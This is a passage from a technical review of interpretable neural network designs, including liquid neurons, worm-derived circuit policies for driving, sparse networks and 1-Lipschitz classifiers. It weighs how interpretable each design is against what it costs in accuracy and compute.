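The first term in the second version is a leak that pulls the state back to zero at a speed set by the constant τ. The second term pulls the state towards a level A, roughly as a biological synapse does. The gate f sets the strength of this pull and depends on the inputs and the states of the neurons that feed into this one.

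While f is constant, the state approaches fA/(1/τ + f), and the remaining distance shrinks to about 37% in a time of

τ_sys = τ/(1 + τf).

This effective time constant changes with the input, hence the name "liquid". If f is never negative and never exceeds W, then

τ/(1 + τW) ≤ τ_sys ≤ τ.

For τ = 1 and W = 4, the lower limit is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the upper limit is 1. With A = 1, the neuron behaves like this:

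| Gate f | Effective time constant | Level the state approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Strong input can make this neuron react up to five times faster, but no input can make it slower than its leak.

Hasani and colleagues also prove that the state never falls below the smaller of 0 and the lowest A, or rises above the larger of 0 and the highest A, provided that it starts within that range. In the example, the range is 0 to 1. A state at 1 can't rise any further, because the leak pulls it down and the pull towards A has vanished. The bounds hold even if the inputs grow without limit.

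Both results rely on a gate that is never negative, such as a sigmoid. Hasani and colleagues also allow other functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, which can be negative. With τ = 2, A = 1 and f = −0.9, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.4x − 0.9, and a state that starts at 0 falls faster and faster.

Boundedness is also weaker than the stability defined in the first section, where disturbances die out. Suppose the neuron in the table excites itself, so f is almost 0 when x is below 0.4 and almost 4 when x is above 0.4. The state falls to 0 if it starts at 0.39 and rises to 0.8 if it starts at 0.41, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.8 while both states stay in range. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes earlier research in which as few as two neurons of an older continuous-time type could settle, oscillate or have two resting states. Explaining a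 bounded network's behavior may therefore require looking far back in its history.

### Wiring from a worm's reflex

The sparse wiring comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 8,000 connections. One of its circuits makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018) describes this reflex as a competition between two command neurons, AVA and AVB. The worm moves forwards if AVB is more active and backwards otherwise.

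In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) kept the wiring of this circuit and trained its parameters for other tasks. The circuit has 11 neurons and 28 of 121 possible connections, so it is 77% sparse. The training method changes the parameters at random and keeps changes that improve the score.

The worm's wiring outperformed random wiring with the same numbers of neurons and connections. On a pole-balancing task, it scored 866 on average and the random circuits scored 138, although both averages include many failed training runs. The comparison measured only performance, so it does not show that the worm's wiring is easier to understand than other wiring of the same size.

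Later controllers, called neural circuit policies, copy the general layout rather than this particular circuit. Sensory neurons feed interneurons, which feed command neurons, which feed motor neurons. The command neurons also connect to each other, which gives the network its memory.

### A robot that parks

The 11-neuron circuit learned to park a simulated wheeled robot and then parked a real one. The robot had to drive forwards, turn left, drive forwards, turn right, drive forwards and stop. Hasani and colleagues coloured the robot's path by each neuron's activity. AVA was highly active during right turns, and AVB during left turns.

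To measure such relationships, they plotted the activity of a motor neuron against that of another neuron, so that the pair traced a curve as the robot moved. The slope between two successive points is positive if both activities rise or fall together, and negative if they move in opposite directions. The method sorts neurons by counting the two kinds of slope. For the motor neuron that turns the robot right, it gave this result:

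| Relationship to the right-turn motor neuron | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Moves with it | AVM, AVD, AVA |
| Moves against it | PVD, PLM, PVC |
| Switches between the two | DVA, AVB |

The published rule, as written, cannot have produced this table. It classifies a relationship as positive if there are more than half as many positive slopes as negative ones, and as negative if there are more than half as many negative slopes as positive ones. With 40 positive and 60 negative slopes, both conditions hold. Any mixture meets at least one of them, so no neuron could end up in the third group. Hasani and colleagues presumably required one sign to be clearly more common.

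The match between AVA and right turns is also not very informative, because the researchers had assigned the motor neurons so that AVA controls right turns and AVB controls left turns. The roles of neurons further from the output are more informative, but the evidence for them is correlational. Ablating PVC during a right turn, for example, would show whether the turn depends on it.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

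*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known controller of this kind, which keeps a car in its lane and was trained on recordings of human drivers. An image network reduces each camera picture to 32 features, and 19 liquid neurons with 253 connections turn these into a steering command. The researchers mapped the output and time constant of every neuron during a drive. According to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement by one of the institutes involved, they could identify each neuron's role in any driving decision.

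That claim covers only the controller. According to the announcement, the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, and a later 19-neuron version of the controller has 1,833. If the original controller was similar in size, about 98% of the parameters belong to the image network. As with the sparse final layers discussed earlier, one can trace how the features lead to the decision but still not know what the features are.

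The comparison with a conventional network is also uneven. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues plotted the activity of 13 liquid neurons and of 64 cells from an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, against the steering output, and 13 curves are easier to read than 64 regardless of the type of neuron.

Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, tested the effects of wiring and neuron type separately. They trained networks of liquid neurons and networks of ordinary continuous-time neurons, each with the four-layer wiring and with full connections. With 19 liquid neurons, the four-layer wiring has 444 connections and the full wiring has 1,577. Without added noise, only the fully connected network of ordinary neurons left the road in 125 simulated drives per season, so either liquid neurons or the four-layer wiring was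 enough to keep the car on the road.

Farsang and colleagues assessed interpretability by correlating each neuron's activity with the curvature of the road and averaging the absolute values of the correlations. If all 19 neurons copied the steering command, the network would score close to 1, even though examining them would show nothing about how it computed that command.

### Scoring neurons with decision trees

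A more demanding test is whether different neurons represent different situations. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from facts about the world, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Each path through the tree is a rule, for instance "the pendulum leans left and is swinging right".

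A neuron with fewer and shorter rules is easier to describe. Wang and colleagues also measured how clearly each rule belongs to a single neuron. They computed how much information the most informative neuron gives about whether the rule applies, subtracted the amount the second most informative neuron gives, and divided the difference by the rule's total uncertainty. If the rule has 1 bit of uncertainty and the two neurons give 0.6 and 0.4 bits, the result is 0.2. The full measure also corrects for overlap between rules.

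They compared six types of network with similar numbers of neurons. These are the results for a simulated running robot and for driving:

| Network | Gap, running | Rules per neuron, running | Gap, driving | Rules per neuron, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.182 | 5.66 | 0.135 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 5.78 | 0.161 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 5.62 | 0.195 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 6.00 | 0.159 | 5.25 |
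| CfC | 0.160 | 5.94 | 0.139 | 5.50 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.216 | 3.94 | 0.390 | 4.12 |

The neural circuit policy had the largest gap on both tasks, by a wide margin in driving. It also needed far fewer rules per neuron for running, but in driving the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had slightly fewer and shorter rules.

Some of the rules are useful in practice. In the running robot, one command neuron followed the phases of the stride, and another was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip over. Monitoring the second neuron might give warning of a fall.

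The comparison probably favours the neural circuit policy somewhat, because Wang and colleagues scored only its command neurons but scored the whole recurrent state of the other recurrent networks. Its interneurons might have been harder to describe. The trees also use information from only one moment at a time, so they can't describe a neuron that responds to a sequence of events. The study had no human participants, and its link to human understanding comes from an earlier study in which people found shorter explanations of a similar kind easier to use.

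### A physical process with known equations

An explanation of a driving controller's neurons can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows what the neurons of a good controller should represent. *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics* (Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using a simulated aluminium electrolysis cell with eight states, such as masses and temperatures, and five control inputs. The networks had to learn how fast each state changes.

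These are ordinary feedforward networks, but a long forecast runs them in a loop. The network predicts the rate of change, the program uses it to advance the state by 30 seconds, and the new state becomes the next input. Errors can therefore compound from step to step, as in a recurrent network.

Lundby and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights, as the elastic net does, and so removed 93% of them. They trained 100 sparse networks from different starting values and drew the connections that remained. For the mass of dissolved alumina, 97 of the 100 had the same structure. The inputs used to predict the mass of the side ledge, a frozen layer at the side of the cell, were also fairly consistent:

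| Input | In the true equation? | Networks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Masses of alumina, aluminium fluoride and cryolite | yes | 100% |
| Bath temperature | yes | 100% |
| Side-ledge mass | yes | 86% |
| Side-ledge temperature | yes | 22% |
| Wall temperature | no | 100% |
| Alumina feed | no | 100% |

The networks consistently used two incorrect inputs and usually omitted a correct one. Lundby and colleagues suggest that the networks use the wall temperature in place of the side-ledge temperature because the two are highly correlated. The alumina feed changes several of the masses between measurements, so its effect seems direct although it is only indirect.

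The most common structures were also too simple. The true equation is nonlinear, but many of the structures had a single unit in each hidden layer, and Lundby and colleagues treat these as linear models. (Strictly, a ReLU unit still has a bend where it switches off.) Although the drawings show the networks accurately, they describe the process poorly. They are still useful because an engineer who knows the chemistry can see the mistakes. Lundby and colleagues show a dense network only as an unreadable tangle and do not try to score it.

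The forecasting comparison used 20 sparse and 20 dense networks. The sparse networks' forecasts drifted slowly away from the truth. The dense networks' forecasts were often accurate at first, but some suddenly diverged, and they did so more often than the sparse networks' forecasts at every training set size. With the strongest penalty and 200,000 training examples, the sparse networks' median error over 200 steps was about seven times that of the dense networks. With a penalty 100 times weaker, their error was half that of the dense networks, and fewer of their forecasts diverged.

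This tendency toward stability has been observed, but it is not guaranteed. The one-number network from the first section is about as sparse as possible, but with a = 1.1 its state can grow without limit. Unlike the liquid neuron's equation, the sparsity penalty does not prevent this.

### Whether the bounds or the size explain the result

Bounded states prevent runaway activity, but they don't ensure that a neuron represents only one feature. Suppose a liquid neuron receives one input that responds to left bends and another that responds to shadows on the road, and both pull its state towards 1. The state stays between 0 and 1, but a high value could indicate either a bend or a shadow. A Lipschitz bound on a network's output doesn't ensure that each neuron represents only one feature either.

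The results of Wang and colleagues also include a useful control. A GRU moves its state towards a target between −1 and 1 at every step, so a state that starts in that range stays in it. GRUs are therefore bounded too, yet their information gap in driving was less than half that of the neural circuit policy. The CfC network, which approximates the liquid neuron's equation but here apparently lacks the layered wiring, did even worse. Both results suggest that the wiring matters more than the bounds.

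But sparse wiring may not be necessary for interpretability either. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, trained nine types of recurrent network to steer a car, all with 19 fully connected neurons. Their preferred type extends the liquid neuron with a second factor that varies its speed. The average correlation between its neurons and the steering output was 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter, while two other types stayed below 0.4 in both seasons. Its saliency maps also changed comparatively little when the researchers added noise to the images. They conclude that dense networks can be interpretable with the right kind of neuron.

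The same study has the most direct evidence on how network size affects interpretability. Some types of neuron have fewer parameters than others, so Farsang and Grosu tried adding neurons to give the networks equal parameter counts. To their surprise, this made the networks less interpretable, and they went back to 19 neurons for every type. They think a small network has to learn a more meaningful feature in each neuron. They give no scores for the larger networks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

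Steering requires only one number, so 19 neurons may be enough. That would reconcile this result with the theory of superposition, which predicts that a shortage of neurons forces each one to do several jobs. Averaging the correlation over all neurons could also explain part of the effect. If a network needs about 19 neurons to follow the road, extra neurons will do something else or very little, and the average will fall even if the original neurons stay the same.

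Descriptions of liquid networks become coarser as the networks get larger. *Adaptive Temporal Dynamics for Personalized Emotion Recognition* (2026) divides a network of 128 liquid neurons into fast, intermediate and slow groups. It presents these groups as a specialisation that emerged by itself, but the clustering method was set to find three groups and would have found them in any spread of time constants. The groups also differed little in how much they relied on memory.

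Small size probably explains much of why researchers could inspect these controllers neuron by neuron, but not all of it, since the neural circuit policies also did well against networks with similar numbers of neurons. It is unclear whether this advantage would hold in a much larger network. Razzaq and colleagues report that developers have scaled liquid-inspired designs to language models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, a scale at which nobody could make a coloured map for every neuron.

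## What the constraints cost in accuracy and compute

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that, contrary to a common assumption, interpretable models don't have to be less accurate than opaque ones. She wrote that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or income. One of her examples, a short list of rules that uses only a person's age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. More generally, she argued that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

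The usual view is that whether interpretability constraints reduce accuracy depends on the problem. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), treat interpretability as a restriction on the functions that training may choose from. The restriction reduces accuracy if it rules out all the best functions, but otherwise it need not. It can even improve accuracy when data is scarce, because a smaller set of functions leaves less room to fit noise.

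Results on tabular data give Rudin's argument some support. For example, plain logistic regression beat Ledent and Liu's SparXnet networks on four of six datasets. Her argument is harder to make for photographs and text because a single pixel or token means little by itself, although she maintains that it can hold there too.

Making a constrained neural network larger can often recover the accuracy lost to the constraints, but the larger network requires more compute.

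### The frontier between loss and circuit size

Gao and colleagues compared their weight-sparse language models by loss on Python code and average circuit size. Among models of the same total size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones had both smaller circuits and lower loss. OpenAI takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable.

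A larger model has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying the positions of L₀ nonzero weights among N takes a number of bits proportional to L₀ log N. Making the model ten times larger therefore adds only about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per nonzero weight, but it takes ten times as much computation if the hardware can't skip the zeros. Longer training doesn't substitute for a larger model, because it improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

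Sparse models seem to predict the same tokens poorly as dense ones do. Per-token losses correlate about as strongly between a sparse and a dense model as between two dense models trained from different random seeds.

The circuit sizes are less reliable than the losses, for the reasons that Drori found, so a stricter test might move the frontier.

The accuracy lost by setting weights to zero also depends on how much a model has to learn. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 416 million weights, 0 to 90% of them zero, to predict steps in simple logic proofs. When the proofs used a narrow range of formats, accuracy stayed high at 75% zeros. More varied formats lowered accuracy, especially at 75% zeros. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so longer training might have recovered some of this loss.

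### Why scattered zeros are slow

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They need more even though a matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand requires only a thousandth as many multiplications as a dense matrix of the same size.

Graphics processors get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply whole rectangular tiles of numbers at once. A tile can have 128 by 256 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the positions are random, a tile of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights. Almost no tile is empty, so the processor can skip very few of them, and nearly all its multiplications are by zero.

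A program can instead handle the nonzero weights individually on the processor's ordinary cores. On an H100, a common processor for AI, the Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the ordinary cores about 60 trillion. By this measure alone, the ordinary cores would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow.

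Training is harder to speed up. Each step involves three matrix multiplications per layer. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third calculates how each weight should change. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. It has to include the weights at zero because the training code selects which weights to keep at every step. If the three take equally long in a dense model, cutting the time for the first two to zero would speed up training at most threefold.

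The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these averages made the models worse. Gao and colleagues ended up training without fast sparse routines, so they also performed the multiplications for weights that were zero. This probably explains much of the extra compute, since a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand then does a thousand times as many multiplications as it needs.

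Dead neurons waste some capacity too, and the models use unusually small attention heads, which seemed easier to interpret but run less efficiently.

### Zeros in regular patterns

Hardware can skip zeros more easily if they follow a pattern. Recent NVIDIA processors support 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the processor stores only the remaining values and their positions. This can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues generally got smaller speedups.

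The pattern also complicates training, which uses each matrix in transposed form, with rows and columns exchanged. If every row of a four-by-four matrix has its two nonzero weights in the first two places, each row fits the pattern. But the first two columns contain no zeros, so the transposed matrix does not fit.

Sparse layers run faster when their nonzero entries are grouped into larger blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combine a compact dense part with a sparse matrix in which 5% of the entries are nonzero. Scattered nonzero entries added too much computing overhead to be practical. With custom software, the layers ran 1.49 times as fast as dense ones when the nonzero entries were in 16 by 16 blocks, and 2.33 times as fast with 64 by 64 blocks.

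However, grouping the nonzero weights into blocks makes circuits harder to read. In a 64-by-64 block, every input connects to every output, so each unit in the block has 64 connections there. The quotation-mark circuit was readable because its main components had 41 connections in total.

### Progress in 2026

Researchers made sparse networks more efficient in 2026, mostly for reasons other than interpretability. *HORST* (2026) argues that the usual adaptive optimisers favour spread-out weights over sparse ones, and proposes an optimiser that corrects for this. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces software that uses scattered zeros to speed up both training and inference substantially. The speedup depends partly on the text being processed, which suggests that it comes at least partly from sparse activations.

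*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse language models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. This saving applies when training data is limited and the sparsity level is chosen to save compute. Gao and colleagues' result looks like the opposite because they measured something different, using much sparser models chosen for their small circuits. Operation counts in such studies usually leave out multiplications by zero, which real hardware may still perform.

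The most direct improvement to interpretable sparse training is Drori's version of the training code, which ran about three times faster than the code Gao and colleagues released. Even if that speedup held for larger models, it would reduce a compute overhead of 100 to 1,000 times only to about 30 to 300 times.

Apart from the compute required, Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. The sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied have only tens of thousands of nonzero weights. Sheng and Fu's 75%-sparse model has about 100 million, but it doesn't overcome the difficulty because a typical neuron still reads from about 500 channels.

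Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by coupling a sparse model to a dense one on a single important subject, such as deception, rather than on everything the dense model does. Factoring an existing model's weights, as Yan and colleagues did, also takes far less compute than sparse training, but so far it has been done only at much milder sparsity.

### The price of few active neurons

Activation sparsity costs much less. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their 35 small story models:

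L = c · M^α · K^β, with c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015.

L is the loss, K is the number of neurons that can be active in each MLP layer, and M is the layer's width as a multiple of the residual stream's 256 channels. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss. For the main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, it gives a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466.

Cutting K from 64 to 8 at a fixed width multiplies the loss by 8^0.015 ≈ 1.03, an increase of about 3%. To cancel this increase, M^α must fall by the same factor, so the width has to grow by

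8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3.

The uncertainty in the two exponents allows anything from about 1.9 to 3.0.

The figure of 2.3 applies to tightening an existing limit. Imposing a limit where there was none requires more, since the main sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with equal loss. The increase in computation could be somewhat smaller, because the layer must compute all 8,192 neurons to pick the largest eight but then needs only eight output vectors. With software that skips the rest, the MLP would do about four times as many multiplications as the dense one.

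Widening also has limits. Doubling the main model's width while keeping K at 8 raised the share of neurons that were almost never active from 3.5% to 22.9%. All 35 models are small, so nobody knows whether the exponents hold for large language models. Sparse attention reduced performance only slightly, even in the larger models of Draye and colleagues.

### A limit on slope that leaves every decision unchanged

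A limit on the Lipschitz constant need not reduce a classifier's accuracy in principle. Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 17 gives "cat" a score of 51 and "dog" a score of 34. Dividing every score by 17 makes the network 1-Lipschitz and changes these scores to 3 and 2. The highest-scoring class stays the same for this and every other input. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) to reject the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are less expressive classifiers. The limit restricts how steeply the scores change, but the boundary between classes can have any shape.

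In one test, a 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 photographs with 99.96% accuracy, which requires memorising nearly every image. The constraint can still limit accuracy when a network predicts quantities instead of classes. If the right answer rises by 5 when the input rises by 1, a 1-Lipschitz network can't match that change without rescaling.

But division alone brings no benefit, as with the rippled function earlier. The network stays exactly as easy to attack. The robustness comes from the gap between the scores relative to the Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula for a guaranteed safe distance:

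(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

An input change smaller than this distance cannot alter the decision. In the example, the distance is about 0.71 both before the division, where it is 17/(17√2), and after it, where it is 1/√2. A useful 1-Lipschitz network therefore has to learn large gaps, which can reduce accuracy.

The drop in accuracy depends on the loss function. The standard loss for two classes is −log σ(τ · y · f(x)), where y is 1 or −1, f(x) is the score, σ is the S-shaped function and τ is a constant that is normally 1. The value of τ hardly matters in an ordinary network, which can scale up its scores, but it matters in a 1-Lipschitz network, which can't. With τ = 1, an example that scores 0.1 on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of 0.64, and one that scores 0.1 on the wrong side has a loss of 0.74. Correcting the mistake lowers the loss by only 0.1,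 so training may misclassify examples near the boundary in order to move others further from it. With τ = 100, the two losses are about 0.00005 and 10, so training strongly favors correcting the mistake.

After adjusting such settings, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. They also show that, at the other extreme, a classifier that maximises the average safe distance, counting mistakes as negative distances, can be barely more accurate than guessing even when the classes don't overlap.

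### Accuracy in practice

The best recent 1-Lipschitz image classifiers are still well below ordinary ones on difficult tasks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion weights. The table gives their accuracy and their certified accuracy, which is the percentage of images that a network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly after any change up to the stated size:

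| Images | Weights | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, trained for larger changes | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 |

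The last two rows show the trade-off most clearly. Training the same design to resist larger changes lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Some of the accuracy loss therefore comes from a shortage of capacity, which more compute can relieve.

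The 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues, whose saliency maps closely matched human attention, did better on ImageNet, scoring six to nine points below an ordinary ResNet-50. They probably did better because their training required smaller gaps.

The constraints add a moderate amount of computation. Hu and colleagues keep the weight matrices orthogonal with at most about five additional matrix multiplications per update. Their one-billion-weight network took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million weights took 10.5 minutes. According to Brau and colleagues, the constrained weights in many designs can be computed once after training, and the network then needs no more computation than an ordinary one. Calculating the safe distance takes no extra computation, since it uses scores the network has already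 produced.

The constraints' effect on the accuracy and compute of transformers is mostly unknown. Brau and colleagues know of no transformers with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove that a modified transformer can approximate any function within a suitable Lipschitz-limited class. This shows that the design is expressive enough, but not that training would find a good model.

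The amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training also varies. Serrurier and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point, while Wong and colleagues found a drop of about 13 points. Most of the difference is probably due to the strength of the training attacks.

Adversarial training adds no compute when the network is in use, but each attack step during training requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps per example, training takes about eight times as much compute as standard training.

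### The costs side by side

The constraints' effects on accuracy and compute can't be ranked directly, because they were measured differently. The comparisons for weight and activation sparsity hold the loss roughly equal and let compute grow. Most of the other comparisons keep the design fixed and measure the drop in accuracy.

| Constraint | Accuracy cost | Compute cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
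| Sparse final layer | 74.0% to 72.2% on ImageNet | About six hours on one processor | Dense layer on the same features |
| Pruning 70% of weights | 81.6% to 80.4% on ImageNet | Two passes of retraining | Dense model with the same retraining |
| Weight-sparse training | None, by design | 100 to 1,000 times more | Dense model of similar ability |
| Eight active neurons per layer | None, by design | Eight times as many MLP neurons | Dense model with equal loss |
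| Sparse attention | Loss up by 0.02 to 0.04 | Additional training | The original model |
| 1-Lipschitz network | 76.0% to 67.0%, or 70.0% if larger | Extra work in training, often none in use | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
| Adversarial training | 1 to 13 points on ImageNet | Several times more in training, none in use | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
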